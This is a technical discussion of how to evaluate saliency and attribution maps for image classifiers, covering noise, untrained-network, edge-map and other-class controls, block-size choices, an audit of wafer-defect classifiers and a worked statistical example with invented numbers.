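Grabska-Barwińska (2020), in *Measuring and improving the quality of visual explanations*, used as the noise control for each photograph's map a map that the same explanation method produced for a different photograph. The two maps have similar smoothness and a similar range of scores, and any fixed grid caused by the strides falls in the same place in both.

The test removes pixels until the network changes its decision, then records the share of the image signal removed,

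e = 1 − ‖x_s‖/‖x‖,

where x is the original photograph, x_s the altered one, and ‖x‖ the photograph's length as a vector. The gain is e for the photograph's own map minus e for the control. If the least important pixels go first, a good map should allow more removal than the control. If the most important go first, it should need less.

The control changed the ranking of the methods. In VGG-16, removing about 4% of the signal, starting with the most important pixels, changed the decision regardless of which method produced the map. By that measure, gradient maps looked as good as FullGrad, which adds up contributions from the network's bias terms. Subtracting the control's score separated the methods, and the results were then similar whether the most or least important pixels were removed first.

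The best VGG-16 map averaged activation times gradient over all hidden layers. When pixels were removed from least to most important, it allowed the removal of 15% more signal than its control did. Averaging only the top three layers was enough to beat FullGrad, while adding gradient times input at the pixels made the map worse. In ResNet-50, the best map averaged only the top two layers, and adding more layers made it worse. The best single-layer maps for ResNet-50 allowed the removal of about 10% more of the image than their controls did, compared with about 2% for the gradient map. By this measure, the gradient map contains only a little information about the particular photograph.

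The control maps also show how much a method's patterns disrupt the network by themselves. In ResNet-50, patterns from layers just before a strided convolution were the most disruptive. VGG-16, which shrinks its feature maps by max-pooling, showed no such effect, so Grabska-Barwińska recommends max-pooling for interpretability. This does not contradict the findings of Muzellec and colleagues, who compared max-pooling with average pooling, not with strided convolution. However, VGG-16 and ResNet-50 differ in many other ways, so comparing them does not isolate the effect of pooling.

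A control map taken from another photograph has its outlines in the wrong places, so a method that only traces edges will beat it. The evaluation therefore also needs an edge map of the tested photograph as a control. Blurring this edge map to match the tested map's smoothness keeps the holes comparable when pixels are removed from the image.

### Untrained networks and other classes

For the next control, an untrained copy of the network produces the map, but the trained network still classifies the altered images. Guided backpropagation can reproduce a photograph even with random weights, so the control map may already contain most of the photograph's outlines. Several sets of random weights are necessary because one set may happen to give an unusually good or bad map.

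Randomising only the last layers is a harder control because the trained filters stay in place. When Zimmermann and Loho randomised the three fully connected layers of VGG-16, the new DeconvNet maps had a rank correlation of 0.999 with the old ones, compared with 0.416 for gradient maps. A deletion test would remove pixels in almost the same order with either DeconvNet map, so the original map would score almost no better than this control. Yet DeconvNet scored 1.72 in their deletion test, slightly above the 1.59 for random pixels. Beating random pixels is therefore no evidence that a map depends on what the last layers have learned.

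A map for another class uses the same trained weights and changes only the class being explained. Poolpol and colleagues used a related control, averaging each method's maps over the three possible diagnoses. The table gives their deletion scores, where lower is better and random patches score 0.512. All the methods except Grad-CAM combine class gradients with the transformer's attention weights, which set how much each patch draws on the others.

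| Method | Map for one class | Average over classes |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.336 | 0.475 |
| Gradient Attention Rollout | 0.336 | 0.409 |
| Grad-SAM | 0.412 | 0.403 |
| GMAR | 0.445 | 0.444 |

Averaging reduced Grad-CAM's lead over random patches by about four fifths but did not reduce the leads of Grad-SAM and GMAR, which apparently depended little on class information. The averaged maps also used absolute gradients instead of positive ones, so class information may not explain the whole change. The transformer classified only 57% of the scans correctly, and the result may not apply to convolutional networks.

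### Equal smoothing and equal layers

Blurring alone can improve a map's score, so a fair comparison requires the same choice of blurs for every method and control. Maps given the same blur can still differ in smoothness, because Grad-CAM maps are smooth to begin with. The frequency spectra that Muzellec and colleagues measured can be used to check how closely the maps match in smoothness. Reporting the unblurred scores as well would show whether the blur has removed fine-grained evidence.

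The layer at which a method computes its map can matter even more. Zimmermann and Loho rewrite a ReLU network as the difference of two convex networks that have only non-negative weights. The rewriting relies on the identity

ReLU(a − b) = max(a, b) − b.

With a = 2 and b = 5, the original unit outputs 0, while the two new networks both carry the value 5. The explanation can therefore use information that the ReLU would have deleted. The SplitCAM method multiplies activations by modified gradients in the new networks, much as LayerCAM multiplies activations by gradients in the original network.

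The evaluation used 566 ImageNet photographs with known object outlines. "Removal" is the pixel-removal score described above, and "peak on object" is the share of photographs in which the highest-scoring pixel lies on the object. Higher values are better for both measures, and layers with higher numbers are deeper in the network.

| Network | Map | Removal | Peak on object |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | SplitCAM, layer 12 | 1.79 | 91% |
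| VGG-16 | SplitCAM, layer 14 | 2.40 | 84% |
| VGG-16 | SplitCAM, layer 26 | 1.59 | 94% |
| VGG-16 | LayerCAM, layer 2 | 2.19 | 86% |
| VGG-16 | LayerCAM, layer 14 | 2.47 | 80% |
| ResNet18 | LayerCAM, second stage | 1.43 | 87% |
| ResNet18 | LayerCAM, last stage | 0.89 | 97% |
| ResNet18 | random pixels | 1.07 | 44% |

At layer 14 of VGG-16, the removal scores of SplitCAM and LayerCAM differ by only 0.07, but SplitCAM's score changes by 0.61 between layers 12 and 14. SplitCAM locates the object best at layer 26 and LayerCAM at layer 2, so comparing their best results mixes the effect of the method with that of the layer. The last-stage map in ResNet18 almost always peaks on the object, yet it scores below random pixels on removal.

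A cleaner comparison keeps the layer fixed and changes only the size of the correction to the gradients. With no effective correction, SplitCAM uses a scaled version of the original gradient. The benefit of the correction depended on the layer. It raised the share of peaks on the object from 87% to 94% at layer 26 but made almost no difference at layer 14.

Zimmermann and Loho chose the layers on 50 separate photographs, which avoids tuning on the test images. But they computed integrated gradients and DeconvNet maps at a single fixed layer, which gave these methods fewer chances to perform well. Comparing methods at the same layer removes this disadvantage, and Rao and colleagues found that doing so eliminated most of Grad-CAM's advantage over integrated gradients. Such a comparison still doesn't detect grids that arise in the layers below, so claims about pixel attribution maps require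 testing those maps as well.

### Block sizes on both sides of the kernel size

An evaluator can vary the size of the holes by dividing the image into blocks, ranking the blocks by average attribution, and removing whole blocks. Every control map has to go through the same procedure. For a 7 by 7 kernel at stride 1, block widths of 3, 7, 14, 28 and 56 pixels range from smaller to larger than the kernel. Among the kernel positions that overlap a removed block, the share entirely inside it rises with block width, from zero to 0.6%, 16%, 42% and 65%.

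If a method outperforms the others only when the removed blocks are narrower than the kernel, its advantage probably comes from hole edges or a stride grid. An advantage that remains with large blocks is better evidence for the method, although they cannot test whether the fine detail is correct. Removing a larger share of single pixels is not a substitute for using larger blocks, because each hole may still be smaller than the kernel.

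### An audit of four architectures

Jia, Zhao and Li (2026), in *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection*, applied several controls to classifiers of semiconductor wafers. The networks sort 64 by 64 maps of working and defective chips into nine defect patterns. DenseNet121 and a ResNet18 with added attention modules are convolutional, while Swin-Tiny and ViT-Tiny are transformers. Swin-Tiny builds a hierarchy of shrinking feature maps, as a convolutional network does, and ViT-Tiny processes 256 small patches at a single resolution.

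Jia and colleagues used Grad-CAM for the first three networks. For ViT-Tiny they used Attention Rollout, which multiplies the attention weights of successive layers to estimate how much each patch contributes. The table gives deletion scores for one trained copy of each network. Lower scores are better. "Zero fill", "random pixels" and "RISE" all replace removed pixels with zeros. The last column gives scores, also with zero fill, on MVTec AD, a set of photographs of manufactured objects and materials.

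| Network | Zero fill | Random pixels | RISE | Blur fill | MVTec AD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | 0.486 | 0.498 | 0.091 | 0.559 | 0.413 |
| DenseNet121 | 0.544 | 0.508 | 0.130 | 0.681 | 0.671 |
| Swin-Tiny | 0.440 | 0.475 | 0.096 | 0.700 | 0.509 |
| ViT-Tiny | 0.221 | 0.480 | 0.093 | 0.693 | 0.770 |

The Grad-CAM maps for the two convolutional networks did little or no better than random pixels. Their average correlation with the defects was 0.04 for ResNet18 and 0.02 for DenseNet121, compared with 0.32 for ViT-Tiny. The maps also hardly varied with the input. ResNet18's had nearly the same blob in the upper left corner for all nine defect patterns, and DenseNet121's mostly had one in a lower corner. A matched-noise control would detect this problem, because the map of any other wafer would score about the same.

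Low resolution may explain part of this. Swin-Tiny's last feature map has only 2 by 2 cells, and the usual strides of ResNet18 and DenseNet121 would also shrink a 64-pixel image to that size. A map with four cells can indicate little more than a quadrant of the image, whereas ViT-Tiny's map has 16 by 16 cells.

To explain the ranking, Jia and colleagues instead propose that an explanation is more faithful if it is based on the operations the network uses to route information, as Attention Rollout is. RISE scored about equally well on all four networks, so the gap seems to come from the explanation methods. But RISE and the deletion test both insert zeros, which probably gives RISE an advantage.

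As further support, they report that Grad-CAM on ViT-Tiny scored 0.492, no better than random. This comparison is weak because the Grad-CAM map in their ViT-Tiny example is blank. If the classifier uses only a separate class token after the last layer, the gradient at the patches is zero there, which makes the Grad-CAM map blank.

The ranking also changed with the fill and the dataset. When pixels were blurred instead of set to zero, ResNet18 came first and ViT-Tiny almost last. Jia and colleagues suggest that blurring a small, well-marked defect leaves enough of it for the network to recognise. On MVTec AD, ViT-Tiny came last even with zero fill. The networks in that test were pretrained on ImageNet and classified items as good or defective, so several changes could explain the reversal.

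ViT-Tiny's lead on the wafers is large compared with the variation between trained copies. Its average deletion score ranged from 0.188 to 0.223 across three copies, while no other network scored below 0.413. But the audit lacks a control based only on the image, such as ranking all defective chips first. Attention Rollout does not depend on the class and partly follows the defects, so such a control might score as well.

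### A worked example

Suppose that removing the top-ranked tenth of the pixels lowers a network's score for "cat" by the amounts below. All numbers in this example are invented.

| Ranking | Drop in class score | Gain of the tested map |
|---|---|---|
| Tested map | 30 points | – |
| Random pixels | 10 points | 20 points |
| Noise with the same smoothness | 22 points | 8 points |
| Map from an untrained copy | 25 points | 5 points |
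| Edge map | 27 points | 3 points |

An evaluation with only the random control would give the map a 20-point advantage, but its advantage over the strongest control, an edge detector, is 3 points. The drops for the controls shouldn't be added together, because they overlap: the map from the untrained copy also contains edges. The 3 points measure what the map adds to an edge detector, not all the evidence in the map, since the cat's outline may itself be evidence. A map for "dog" should also be tested, in case the 3 points come from marks that would appear for any animal.

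The 3-point difference between the tested map and the edge map counts only if it is consistent across photographs. To check this, the comparison should calculate the difference between the two maps on each photograph and then average those differences. If they have a standard deviation of 20 points, 100 photographs give a standard error of 2 points and a 95% interval from about −1 to 7. With 1,000 photographs, the interval narrows to about 1.8 to 4.2.

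That interval describes only one trained network. Suppose five networks, trained from different random starting weights, give gains of 6, 1, 4, −1 and 5 points. The average is still 3, but its 95% interval across networks runs from −0.6 to 6.6. With the same average and spread, seven networks would give an interval from 0.3 to 5.7. Grabska-Barwińska reports p-values below 10⁻¹³⁰ for some comparisons in VGG-16, but they reflect the number of photographs and don't show whether another trained copy would give the same result.

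The evaluator should choose the layer, blur and fill on a separate set of photographs and then keep them fixed. They should run the noise and untrained-network controls with several random draws each. The gain should also hold with a second kind of fill, with block sizes both smaller and larger than the kernel, and in a second architecture with different strides. If it appears only with small blocks in one architecture, a filter effect remains the more likely explanation.
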